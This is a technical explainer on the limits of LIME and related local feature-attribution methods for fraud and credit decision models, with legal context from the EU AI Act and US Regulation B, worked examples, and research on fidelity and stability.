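EU member states agreed their position on a reform of the GDPR on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times, in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had agreed theirs. The reform is therefore not yet law in December 2026. An early Council draft seemed to drop the proposed changes to the GDPR's article on automated decisions, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

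The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help. Article 86, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, applies when an organisation bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a high-risk AI system. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring but excludes detecting financial fraud. Article 86 could therefore cover a lender's review queue, but it would not cover the retailer's fraud queue.

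Article 86 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) had postponed much of the Act a few days earlier, but not Article 86. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum also shows no change to the general date. The article may have little force for now, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, the amended Act applies only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

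*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 should meet the standard of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and that official guidelines should make this clear. It also notes that Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right.

Article 14, on human oversight, is the only one of these provisions that deals with what the reviewer can understand. It mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid to reading a system's output but does not specify a method. For Annex III systems, it too applies only from December 2027.

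In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses a credit application to disclose its principal reasons. Official commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored, and advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that in May 2025 the regulator withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B.

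None of these laws requires LIME or a similar method. A lender could take its four reasons from the longest bars in a LIME chart, but if the surrogate approximated the model poorly, the notice could include a false reason. A global attribution would more clearly fail, because every applicant would get the same four reasons.

### Where a global attribution does better

An auditor deciding whether a model is fit for use needs to know what it relies on across all cases, and reading explanations one at a time is a slow way to find out.

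The managers who set the review band also need figures across many cases. The cut-offs depend on how often the model is wrong at each score and how many orders the analysts can handle, and an explanation of a single order provides neither. A global attribution over the orders near a cut-off can help by identifying the features that put orders in the band. If one feature sends hundreds of orders to review but barely separates fraudulent orders from legitimate ones, improving that feature may save more work than moving the cut-off.

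Some faults are also hard to notice when reviewing one order at a time. Suppose 18 of the 20 forwarding orders are honest purchases by customers who live where the retailer does not deliver. Five analysts sharing the queue would each see about four of the 20, perhaps weeks apart. Each analyst could correctly approve the honest orders and never notice a pattern. If the developers averaged the feature attributions over all the flagged orders that analysts later approved, the forwarding address could rank first, and they could then correct the model.

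### SP-LIME

SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick") is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for choosing a varied selection of explained predictions, from which a person can judge the whole model:

1. LIME explains every case in a large set. The results go into a table *W* with a row for each case and a column for each feature. Each cell holds the size of the feature's coefficient without its sign, or zero if the feature is not in the explanation.
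2. Each feature gets an importance, *I<sub>j</sub>* = √(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *W<sub>ij</sub>*).
3. The user sets a budget *B*, the number of explanations that somebody has the patience to read.
4. The program picks the case whose explanation covers the most importance. It then keeps adding whichever case contributes the most importance from features that the earlier picks have not covered, until it has *B* cases.

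The quantity that the program tries to maximise is the coverage of the chosen set *V*:

*c*(*V*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *I<sub>j</sub>* × [1 if some case in *V* has *W<sub>ij</sub>* > 0, otherwise 0]

Finding the best set of cases is computationally hard. But coverage is *submodular*, meaning that a case adds less as the set grows, so repeatedly picking the case that adds the most is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage.

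This rule represents rare features better than a plain average does. Suppose LIME recovers the influences in the earlier example exactly. The forwarding address then has an importance of √(20 × 0.40), or 2.8, and the nudge of 0.02 has an importance of √(1,000 × 0.02), or 4.5. If the nudge appears in every explanation, the first pick covers it, and it adds nothing to the score of later picks. The forwarding address still adds 2.8 until the program picks a case that has one, so with a reasonable budget the set is likely to include one of the 20.

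But someone who reads that explanation cannot tell whether the model treats 20 orders this way or 200. The formula also counts a feature as covered even if its coefficient is tiny, so the chosen case may be the one where the feature matters least. And the method takes a lot of computation, because LIME has to explain every case in the large set first.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with another simulation, in which the user had to choose the better of two random forests. The forests were almost equally accurate on the validation data, but their accuracy on the test data differed by at least five percentage points. The researchers had added ten misleading features that were more common in one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. Over 800 runs, simulated users who saw LIME explanations chosen by SP-LIME identified the better forest more often than those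 who saw randomly chosen explanations, especially when they saw only a few. However, each added feature appeared in 10% of the examples in one class and 20% in the other, so the test provides little evidence about features as rare as the forwarding address.

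## How closely does LIME match the model around an edge case?

How closely LIME matches the model depends on the kernel width, which sets how large an area around the edge case counts. Changing the width can change the explanation of the same decision, sometimes even reversing the sign of a feature's weight.

### A sign that depends on the kernel width

Suppose a fraud model's output depends on one feature, *x*. The output is 0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 at *x* = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the case under review is at *x* = 0. LIME makes one copy at each of the five values. Because the values and weights are symmetrical around zero, the slope of the fitted line is

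slope = Σ *w* *x* *f*(*x*) / Σ *w* *x*²,

where *w* is a copy's weight. With equal weights this comes to (−1.8 − 0.4 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 10 = −0.14. If only the copies at −1, 0 and 1 count, it is (−0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = +0.10. The first line tells the analyst that a higher *x* lowers the risk of fraud, and the second that it raises it.

The model's output rises with *x* close to the case and falls over the wider range, so neither line is a mistake. The next table uses the exponential weights from the original LIME paper.

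| Kernel width σ | Slope | Weighted *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | +0.05 | 0.17 |
| 1.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited (equal weights) | −0.14 | 0.58 |

At a width of 1.2, the bar disappears, although the model's output varies between 0.1 and 0.9. The narrowest width has a perfect *R*², but its line predicts 0.7 at *x* = 2, where the model gives 0.1. An analyst who wants to know the effect of a small change needs the narrow fit, but cannot tell from the bar alone whether they have it.

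This also happens with real models. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a smooth regression model of wine quality and saw a coefficient change sign. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document. It was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which is not far below the default of 0.25. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

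### How local the default is

For tables, the default setting is barely local at all. With four ranges per feature, a copy has a one-in-four chance of matching the case on any given feature, and each mismatch multiplies the copy's weight by exp(−1/2σ²). After weighting, the share of copies that match the case on a feature is therefore

(1/4) / (1/4 + 3/4 × exp(−1/2σ²)).

A narrow neighbourhood would push this share towards 100%. If all 111 of the retailer's features were continuous, the default width of 7.9 would raise it from 25% to 25.2%. With ten features, the default width would raise it to 26.7%.

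Garreau and von Luxburg also argue, in general terms, that a large width becomes redundant, so every copy might as well count equally. Each bar then compares the model's average score when that feature is inside the case's range with its average score when the feature is outside it, and the rest of the order hardly affects the result. Two customers whose accounts fall in the same quarter of the age distribution would get nearly the same bar for account age, even if one is buying a $420 lens and the other a $9 phone case. Such a bar is closer to a global attribution read at the order's account age than to an explanation of that particular order.

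Narrowing the kernel does not solve the problem by itself. A width of 0.39 would raise the matching share to 90%, but it would leave LIME almost nothing to fit. A typical copy differs from the case on about 83 of the 111 features, and at that width its weight would be around 10<sup>−119</sup>.

### Global features can hide local ones

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that LIME's sampling favours features with global influence over those that matter only in a small region. In a decision tree, for example, the questions near the root affect almost every case, while those near the leaves affect only a few.

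The first test used LIME to explain a random forest that had learned to tell apart two interlocking crescents, made up of 1,000 points in total. The lines LIME fitted for three separate points had similar slopes, although the forest's decision boundary ran in a different direction near each one. The lines roughly followed the overall shape of the boundary.

To measure how closely the surrogate matches the model near each case, Laugel and colleagues drew a small sphere around the case, with a radius of 5% of the distance to the farthest case in the dataset. They filled the sphere with random points and compared the surrogate with the model on those points. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that the surrogate ranks two points from opposite sides of the model's boundary in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5.

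They also proposed an alternative to LIME's sampling. Their program searches outwards from the case until it finds the nearest point where the model's decision switches. It then draws all its samples from a sphere around that point and fits the surrogate to them. The table gives average local fidelity.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Sampling around the nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
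| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the credit data, the closest of these datasets to a real review queue, LIME put about one pair in three in the wrong order. Sampling around the boundary cut this to about one in seven. LIME's results also varied a lot between customers, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so an explanation one standard deviation below the average was worse than guessing. Tuning the width for each dataset improved the credit results by only 0.03 and made the tennis results slightly worse.

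These averages cover whole test sets, so they do not show how LIME does on borderline cases. An ambiguous case already lies close to the boundary, so moving the centre of the sampling to the boundary would change little. The benefit would probably come from drawing samples from a small area instead of from the whole dataset.

A review band also requires a choice between two boundaries. An order with a score of 560 is 60 points above the cut-off for automatic approval and 57 below the cut-off for automatic rejection. A surrogate fitted at 500 would describe what keeps the order from automatic approval, and one fitted at 617 would describe what keeps it from automatic rejection, so their bars could differ. For novel cases with confident scores, even the nearest boundary may be far away.

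### When coefficients track the model, vanish or change sign

If the model itself is linear, its output changes by a fixed amount, *a<sub>j</sub>*, for each unit of feature *j*. This is the model's *partial derivative* for that feature. A good explanation should at least recover it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME does in this case, and their result amounts to

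β<sub>*j*</sub> = *a<sub>j</sub>* × (average of feature *j* inside the case's range − average outside it),

with both averages taken over the weighted copies. The coefficient is proportional to the partial derivative, as already noted, but the factor in brackets differs between features and can be zero.

One test used a model with ten features whose output, 10*x*<sub>1</sub> − 10*x*<sub>2</sub>, depended on only two of them. Those two features matter equally, but with a kernel width of 1, LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. With a kernel width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished but the first did not.

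*Explaining the Explainer* analyses a modified LIME whose weights depend on the exact distance between a copy and the case. The later paper by Garreau and von Luxburg covers the default software, where the formula for linear models does not depend on the kernel width. The number of ranges each feature is divided into causes the problems instead.

Changing the number of ranges LIME divides a feature into can remove that feature from the explanation. Suppose account ages are spread evenly from 0 to 20 years, and the model's score falls by 10 points for each year. The account under review is 11 years old. With the default four ranges, it falls in the 10 to 15 year range, which has an average of 12.5. The other three ranges have averages of 2.5, 7.5 and 17.5, or 9.2 overall. The coefficient is −10 × (12.5 − 9.2), or about −33 points. With five ranges, the account falls in the 8 to 12 year range,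 which has an average of 10. The other four ranges also average 10 overall, so the coefficient is zero and the explanation no longer includes account age. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect for all ten features of a linear model by switching from four ranges to five.

The sign of a bar can also flip between similar accounts. With four ranges, a nine-year-old account gets a bar of +33 and an eleven-year-old account gets −33, although the model's scores for the two differ by only 20 points and each extra year changes the score by the same amount. The bars make sense as comparisons with the other ranges, but an analyst who reads them as the effect of a slightly older or younger account would get the direction wrong for the nine-year-old account.

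With tree-based models, such as the retailer's random forest, LIME can produce bars for features that have no effect near the case. Suppose a model adds 300 points when an account is in the youngest quarter *and* the order value is in the top quarter, and otherwise adds nothing. The order under review comes from a young account but is in the cheapest quarter. If all copies are weighted equally, those with a young account average 75 points, because a quarter of them have a high value, and copies with older accounts average zero. LIME therefore gives the young account a bar of +75 and the low value a bar of −25. But changing this account's age would not change the score, while raising the order value to the top quarter would add 300 points.

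Garreau and von Luxburg call such bars artefacts and trace them to the way LIME measures distance. LIME counts the features whose range has changed, so a copy with a very different order value is still only one step away. They expect the effect to be less visible with many features, because few cases then line up with a distant peak.

Cases that fall in the same range on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random variation between runs, so the surrogate cannot match the model's score for each case when those scores differ. The theory also covers only cases within the range of the training data, so its results may not hold for the $90,000 order.

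### Neighbourhoods that are too small

Using a very narrow neighbourhood to avoid the blurring that wide ones cause can leave every feature with a coefficient of zero. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found this at a width of 0.1 when they used LIME, with ranges turned off, to explain a random forest that classifies wines. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

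The zeros arise because almost all the weight falls on the case itself, and a constant fits a single point perfectly. A nonzero slope then barely improves the fit, so LIME's ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients almost to zero. In the five-value example, suppose LIME draws 1,000 copies at each value and uses its default penalty of 1. The slope is 0.097 at a width of 0.5, close to the true local slope of 0.10, but only 0.003 at a width of 0.3.

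Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME, chooses the copies and the neighbourhood together. (Another method, Stabilized-LIME, has the same abbreviation.) For tables, s-LIME draws copies from a bell curve centred on the case and weights them all equally. The curve's spread is the neighbourhood's width, so some copies are always at a useful distance, however small the width. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's partial derivatives.

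s-LIME found all the important features of logistic regression models, where those features are known, on both of the tabular datasets tested. LIME found 88% of them on a diabetes dataset and 52% on Compas, a dataset about criminal reoffending. The improvement was much smaller for random forests, where *R*² rose from 0.58 to 0.62 on the diabetes data and stayed at 0.30 on Compas. A forest's output is constant within each box-shaped region of the inputs, so its partial derivatives are zero almost everywhere. An s-LIME explanation with a small enough width would be all zeros, and this time it would be accurate. The retailer's analysts would need a wider neighbourhood, and someone would still have to choose the width.

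Different cases may also need different widths. In s-LIME explanations of the same deep neural network, the best widths for three cases were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

### Copies that could not exist

LIME draws each feature independently, so many of its copies are unrealistic. Suppose two features, such as account age and time since first purchase, always fall in the same quarter of their distributions. In 75% of LIME's copies, they fall in different quarters. With five such pairs, only about one copy in 1,000 is realistic on all of them.

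The model scores the unrealistic copies even though no training data supports those scores, just as none supported the score for the $90,000 order. LIME still fits its bars to those scores. Its weights depend on how many features have changed, not on whether the combination is possible, so they do not screen out the unrealistic copies.

CALIME, a variant of LIME, is designed to keep related features consistent by first learning the causal relationships between them from a reference dataset. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared it with LIME on 18 neural networks for tabular data. CALIME's average *R*² was 0.61, against 0.50 for LIME, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the study scored each method on copies drawn in that method's own way. CALIME's explanations were also much less stable and took about a minute each, while LIME's took a fraction of a second.

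In images, LIME hides a patch by filling it with its average colour, which hardly changes a patch that is already uniform, such as clear sky. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) derive a formula for wide kernels, which suggests that such a patch can get a coefficient near zero even if the model relies on it. They also mention that LIME is vulnerable to deliberate attack, since someone can build a model that appears harmless when explained by such methods.

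### Why a high *R*² does not validate an explanation

Researchers measure fidelity in several ways, and a surrogate can do well on each of them without explaining the decision.

| Measure | What it captures | How a poor explanation can score well |
|---|---|---|
| *R*² | Share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces | The copies are unrealistic or too far from the case |
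| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Typical gap between the two scores | The model's score hardly varies nearby, so a constant fits |
| AUC | Whether the surrogate ranks points on either side of the boundary correctly | The ranking is right but the scores are wrong |
| Recall | Share of the truly important features that the explanation includes | The features are right but their signs or sizes are wrong |

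Recall comes closest to what an analyst needs, but researchers can compute it only for models simple enough that the important features are known. For one such model, the logistic regression on the diabetes data, Gaudel and colleagues report that LIME missed 12% of the important features despite an average *R*² of 0.99.

They still recommend *R*² for choosing a kernel width. In their time-series tests, the width with the highest *R*² also gave the explanation that best covered the truly important parts of the series. This use is easier to defend because it compares several surrogates for the same case. A single high *R*² on an analyst's screen would only show that the surrogate fits the copies it was tested on.

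Agreement on the decision is even weaker evidence of a close match. Khadka and colleagues illustrate this with a case far from the decision boundary, where the model puts every nearby point in the same class. Any line that passes outside the neighbourhood then agrees with the model perfectly, whatever the line's direction. Agreement is harder to achieve near the boundary, so it is stronger evidence when the case is ambiguous.

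A better test for a review queue would use real orders that resemble the case under review. The model has already scored these orders, and none of them has an impossible combination of feature values. A novel case may have too few similar orders for this test, which would be worth telling the analyst.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Three recent methods are designed to match the model more closely than LIME does. One changes both the sampling and the surrogate, another changes where the samples lie, and the third replaces the linear surrogate with a kind of tree.

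In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue that LIME's default width is too large to count as local. Garreau and von Luxburg had defended the default because smaller widths can make the coefficients vanish. Both positions are reasonable, since a narrower neighbourhood works only if the copies come from inside it. Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, draws the copies from a ball around the case, then fits a line that can bend at chosen thresholds and include combinations of features.

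Across five datasets, three kinds of model and six widths, HF-LIME's RMSE was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. Most of that gain seems to come from the sampling, since LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same kind of ball but keeps a linear surrogate, cut the error by 47%. The test points also came from the ball, which favors LEMON and HF-LIME over LIME.

For a random forest on credit data at the default kernel width, the RMSE was 0.320 for LIME, 0.145 for LEMON and 0.090 for HF-LIME. If the retailer's scores ran from 0 to 1, its review band would be 0.117 wide. LIME's error is nearly three times that width, and even HF-LIME's is about three-quarters of it. At a kernel width of 0.1, the errors fell to 0.092, 0.045 and 0.018, but over a much smaller neighbourhood.

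The five-value example shows what the bends cost in readability. This formula matches all five of the model's outputs:

0.5 + 0.1*x* + 0.6 × max(0, −1 − *x*) − 0.6 × max(0, *x* − 1).

The bent line is right everywhere the straight line was wrong, but a single bar can't represent it. HF-LIME adds up the coefficients for each feature, which gives one number per feature again but drops the thresholds that improved the fit. Shrestha and colleagues say the bent line is about as easy to interpret as a straight one, but they did not test this on readers.

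Khadka and colleagues propose ABLE, which fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but uses samples at the model's decision boundary. ABLE draws 150 points close to the case, nudges each one until the model's decision switches, then nudges the result back until the decision returns. It fits the surrogate to the resulting 150 pairs of points, which straddle the boundary.

The ABLE variant that did best on average had a mean *R*² of 0.906 across the 18 neural networks, compared with 0.502 for LIME. As in the CALIME comparison, each method was tested on its own set of points. ABLE's points were very close to the case being explained, where almost any model is easier to imitate, so the gap probably overstates the improvement. LIME also beat every version of ABLE on one network, by 0.946 to 0.874.

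ABLE's bars are as easy to read as LIME's, but they show what would switch the decision rather than what produced this score. Three of its four variants need the model's gradients, which a random forest does not provide. The fourth needs only the model's outputs, but Khadka and colleagues did not test it on a forest. That variant had a mean *R*² of 0.831 and took two to four seconds per explanation.

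Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, change only LIME's surrogate. Their method, NDT-LIME, fits an ordinary decision tree to the copies and converts it into a small neural network, which turns the tree's yes-or-no splits into gradual transitions. It then adjusts the network to match the model more closely.

In tests on a large neural network for each of eight datasets, NDT-LIME had a higher *R*² than a linear surrogate on seven. On California house prices, *R*² rose from 0.297 with the linear surrogate to 0.960 with NDT-LIME. On the eighth dataset, house prices in Ames, Iowa, NDT-LIME scored lower, at 0.713 against 0.865. The linear surrogate averaged 0.51 across the eight datasets, almost the same as LIME's average in Khadka and colleagues' test. Judging by both tests, a linear surrogate reproduces about half of the variation in a neural network's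 scores.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos write that a reader can still follow a path through the softened tree and extract rules from it. But when the questions have gradual answers, a case goes partly down several branches at once, so a single path only approximates how the tree handles the case. Their comparison also includes LIME with an ordinary decision tree as the surrogate. It averages 0.60, against 0.75 for NDT-LIME, but an analyst could read its rules exactly as the surrogate applies them.

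## How stable is a LIME explanation?

A LIME chart can change between runs on the same order because LIME draws its altered copies of the order at random. It can also change after a very small change to the input, or when the organisation replaces its model with an equally accurate one. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, counts all of these as instability and notes that the reader of an explanation cannot tell which one caused a change. The cause matters because drawing more copies reduces random variation but doesn't help when the input or model has changed.

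### Random noise

LIME's random number generator starts from a number called the *seed*. A new seed produces new copies, and the fitted coefficients come out slightly different. Take two features whose coefficients would settle at 0.12 and 0.10 with unlimited copies. In a single run, each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The gap between them then averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.02²), or 0.028. The features swap places whenever the errors push the gap below zero:

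*P*(swap) = Φ(−0.02 / 0.028) = Φ(−0.71) ≈ 0.24,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The analyst therefore sees the wrong feature ranked higher in about 24% of runs. If they reload the page with a new seed, the order changes about 36% of the time.

The errors shrink with the square root of the number of copies. Using four times as many copies halves each error to 0.01 and cuts the swap rate to about 8%. Cutting it to 1% would take about 11 times the original number. Halving the gap between two coefficients quadruples the number of copies needed to keep the same swap rate.

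This noise comes from the parts of the model's behavior that the surrogate fails to capture. If a linear formula matched the model exactly, almost any set of perturbed copies would lead to the same coefficients. A model can be accurate and still be hard to imitate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports uncertain LIME explanations even for models with high test accuracy.

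In *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME 100 times to explain one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 perturbed copies of the case and chose five features. Only three features appeared consistently. The other two places went to different features from run to run, so an analyst would mostly see changes at the bottom of the list.

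### Noise compared with a real change

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this noise and compared it with the effect of a real change to the input. The model was a random forest that uses 12 features to predict whether someone in a US census dataset earns over $50,000. The study ran LIME five times on each of 120 test cases, with 5,000 copies per run. It also ran KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model, three times on each case.

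Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age range, without retraining the forest, and explained the cases again. Patel tried six versions, using three, five or ten ranges of either equal width or equal population. With three ranges of equal width, everyone under about 41 was assigned an age of 29. The table gives the typical change in the attribution for age, divided by the change from re-running the same method with a new seed. A ratio of 1 means that rounding the ages changed the attribution no more than a new seed did.

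| Age ranges | LIME, equal width | LIME, equal population | KernelSHAP, equal width | KernelSHAP, equal population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.23 | 1.15 | 59.43 | 17.02 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 9.06 | 9.89 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 3.43 | 2.38 |

In four of the six versions, changing the input changed LIME's attribution no more than re-running LIME did. Someone comparing two single LIME charts could not have told whether a difference came from the input or from the re-run. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeats than KernelSHAP.

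But KernelSHAP made 60,000 model queries (1,500 combinations of features against 40 background cases each), while LIME made 5,000. Patel acknowledges this difference. By the square-root rule, using 60,000 copies would reduce LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5, which might close most of the gap. The result applies to the settings tested and does not show that LIME is noisier for the same number of queries.

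LIME's noise was also small in absolute terms. The coefficient for age typically differed by 0.0022 between two runs, which implies an error of about 0.0023 in each. If every feature varied this little, coefficients of 0.12 and 0.10 would almost never swap ranks, and the three most important features were usually the same in both runs. With only 50 copies, Captum's default, the error would be about 0.023, ten times as large, and swaps would be as common as in the worked example.

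### Measures of stability

Researchers often use Kendall's *W* to measure agreement between the rankings from repeated LIME runs, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the rankings are identical. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports an average *W* of 0.889 for the ten most influential patches, based on 100 images with ten runs each. This average does not measure how stable each position in the ranking is.

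*k-stability*, from Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, is designed to answer that question. The software runs the explainer many times and estimates the distribution of each feature's attribution. It then measures how far two features' distributions, *p* and *q*, are apart:

*d*(*p*, *q*) = 1 − ∫ min(*p*, *q*) / ∫ max(*p*, *q*).

The distance is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is *k*-stable if its top *k* features are all at least a chosen distance apart, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and averages Δ apart, the distance is (2Φ(*z*) − 1) / Φ(*z*), where *z* = Δ/2σ. The two features in the worked example are 0.55 apart, or 0.81 with four times as many copies. Reaching 0.9 would take about seven times the original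 number of copies, and the two features would still swap ranks in about 3% of runs.

Conti and colleagues ran each explainer 50 times on 50 cases from each of four datasets. With a random forest on the customer churn and diabetes data, SHAP had a higher *k* than LIME in every case. On the heart disease data, LIME did at least as well as SHAP in 36% of cases.

They also tested whether the top features were clearly separated from the rest, ignoring the order within the top group. For the churn data, LIME's top four were clearly separated in about 30% of cases and its top six in about 60%. A display that always shows four bars may therefore cut the list between two features that LIME cannot separate. Software could instead end the list where there is a clear gap.

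Another 2026 measure uses how often the same group of features comes out on top. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) compares the odds of getting that group in a rerun with the odds assumed beforehand. For a group of three features, the assumed probability is 1/2³, or odds of 1 to 7. If 40 of 50 runs produce the group, the observed odds are 4 to 1, and the weight of evidence is ln(4 × 7), or 3.3. A positive value means the group appears more often than assumed. The same formula can test a group chosen by an expert, in which case it measures agreement with the expert as well as stability.

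The type of model also affects stability. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored LIME with its own stability index on several business datasets. On German credit data, explanations of a random forest scored 0.791, while those of LightGBM, which builds each tree to correct the errors of earlier ones, scored 0.636. This is mildly good news for the retailer, whose model is a random forest.

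### More parts, more noise

LIME needs more copies when it divides a case into more parts. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested this on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, which their classifier often confused. They divided the pages in several ways and compared the rankings from repeated runs, scoring identical rankings as 1.

| Way of dividing the page | Agreement between runs | Surrogate's *R*² |
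|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Blocks of text only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Blocks of text plus 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Superpixels suit photographs but break up lines of text. The 4 × 4 grid gave the most stable explanations, partly because it has only 16 parts to rank. But text blocks more accurately identified what the classifier relied on, because when the researchers hid the top-ranked parts first, the classifier's confidence fell faster with text blocks than with the grid.

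The choice between text blocks and SLIC also affected whether a reviewer could spot a fault. Many pages in the dataset carry identification codes that reveal the document type. LIME with text blocks ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. With SLIC, the code was among the top five parts on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39.

### Small changes in the input

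Extra copies cannot prevent the jumps that LIME's default ranges cause. In the earlier example with four ranges, the bar for account age switches from +33 to −33 at exactly ten years. If an account reaches ten years while its order waits in the queue overnight, the bar changes from red to green, although the model's score falls by less than 0.03 points.

One way to measure this kind of sensitivity is to compare the change in the explanation *e* with the change in the input, for the worst nearby case *x′*:

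*L*(*x*) = max ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x′*)‖ / ‖*x* − *x′*‖.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure of this type in 2018 and found that common explanation methods did poorly on it, as Patel recounts. But a faithful explanation can also get a large value. Conti and colleagues describe a later objection, that the measure assumes the model behaves similarly on both inputs. If adding $1 to an order really does raise the fraud score by 100 points, a faithful explanation has to change as well. Later measures therefore divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output or in its internal representation of the case.

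### Are edge cases worse?

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested whether explanations vary more when the model is unsure, though only for SHAP. They explained each case five times and compared uncertain predictions (probability between 0.4 and 0.6) with confident ones (at most 0.1 or at least 0.9). Explanations were generally less consistent for the uncertain predictions. On a dataset of 45,000 credit records, however, explanations varied more for the confident predictions with several types of model.

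Hwang and colleagues suggest that a confident prediction can have several small attributions of nearly equal size, so slight noise can reorder them. On the same credit records, differences in attribution size looked negligible, but the top three features often changed. Patel found that the rankings stayed steady while the sizes shifted. A study that reports only rankings or only sizes can therefore miss the instability.

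These SHAP results may not apply to LIME. Much of SHAP's variation in these tests came from drawing a new set of background cases for each run, and LIME has no such step. No study appears to have grouped LIME reruns by the model's confidence in the same way.

The closest evidence comes from Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*. For each case, they found the nearest point on the model's decision boundary and ran LIME repeatedly at both places. In about 94% of comparisons, the explanation was more stable at the original case than at the boundary. This suggests that ambiguous cases get noisier explanations. However, the models were a logistic regression and two small neural networks, and the boundary points were synthetic inputs, not real cases.

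Distance from the boundary was one factor, but explanations were also unsteady when two parts of the boundary were about equally close, because each run's copies could reflect a different mix of the two. Madaan and colleagues predicted that an explanation would be steady if the second-nearest boundary point was at least 5% farther away than the nearest. For LIME, this rule classified about 96% of cases correctly on a diabetes dataset. About 69% of those cases had almost no noise, so the average over a dataset can hide a minority of very unsteady explanations.

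If a fraud queue uses LIME's default settings for tabular data, the difference in stability between easy and ambiguous orders may be smaller, because LIME uses much the same perturbed copies for both. The retailer could test this by running LIME ten times on each of a few hundred orders from inside and outside the review band.

A stable explanation can also make a doubtful score look more certain than it is. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that LIME takes the model's prediction as given and ignores the model's uncertainty about it. The bars for an order with a score of 560 look just as definite as those for an order with a score of 950.

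### A different model, different reasons

Two models can reach the same decision using different features. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP feature rankings for cases on which all five agreed. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

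In one test on 200 people from a census dataset, a tree-based model called XGBoost and a logistic regression made identical predictions about income, but their top three features differed by at least one in 99.5% of cases. XGBoost's top features were mainly marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. If the models were deciding on loans, the reasons given to an applicant would depend on which model the lender used.

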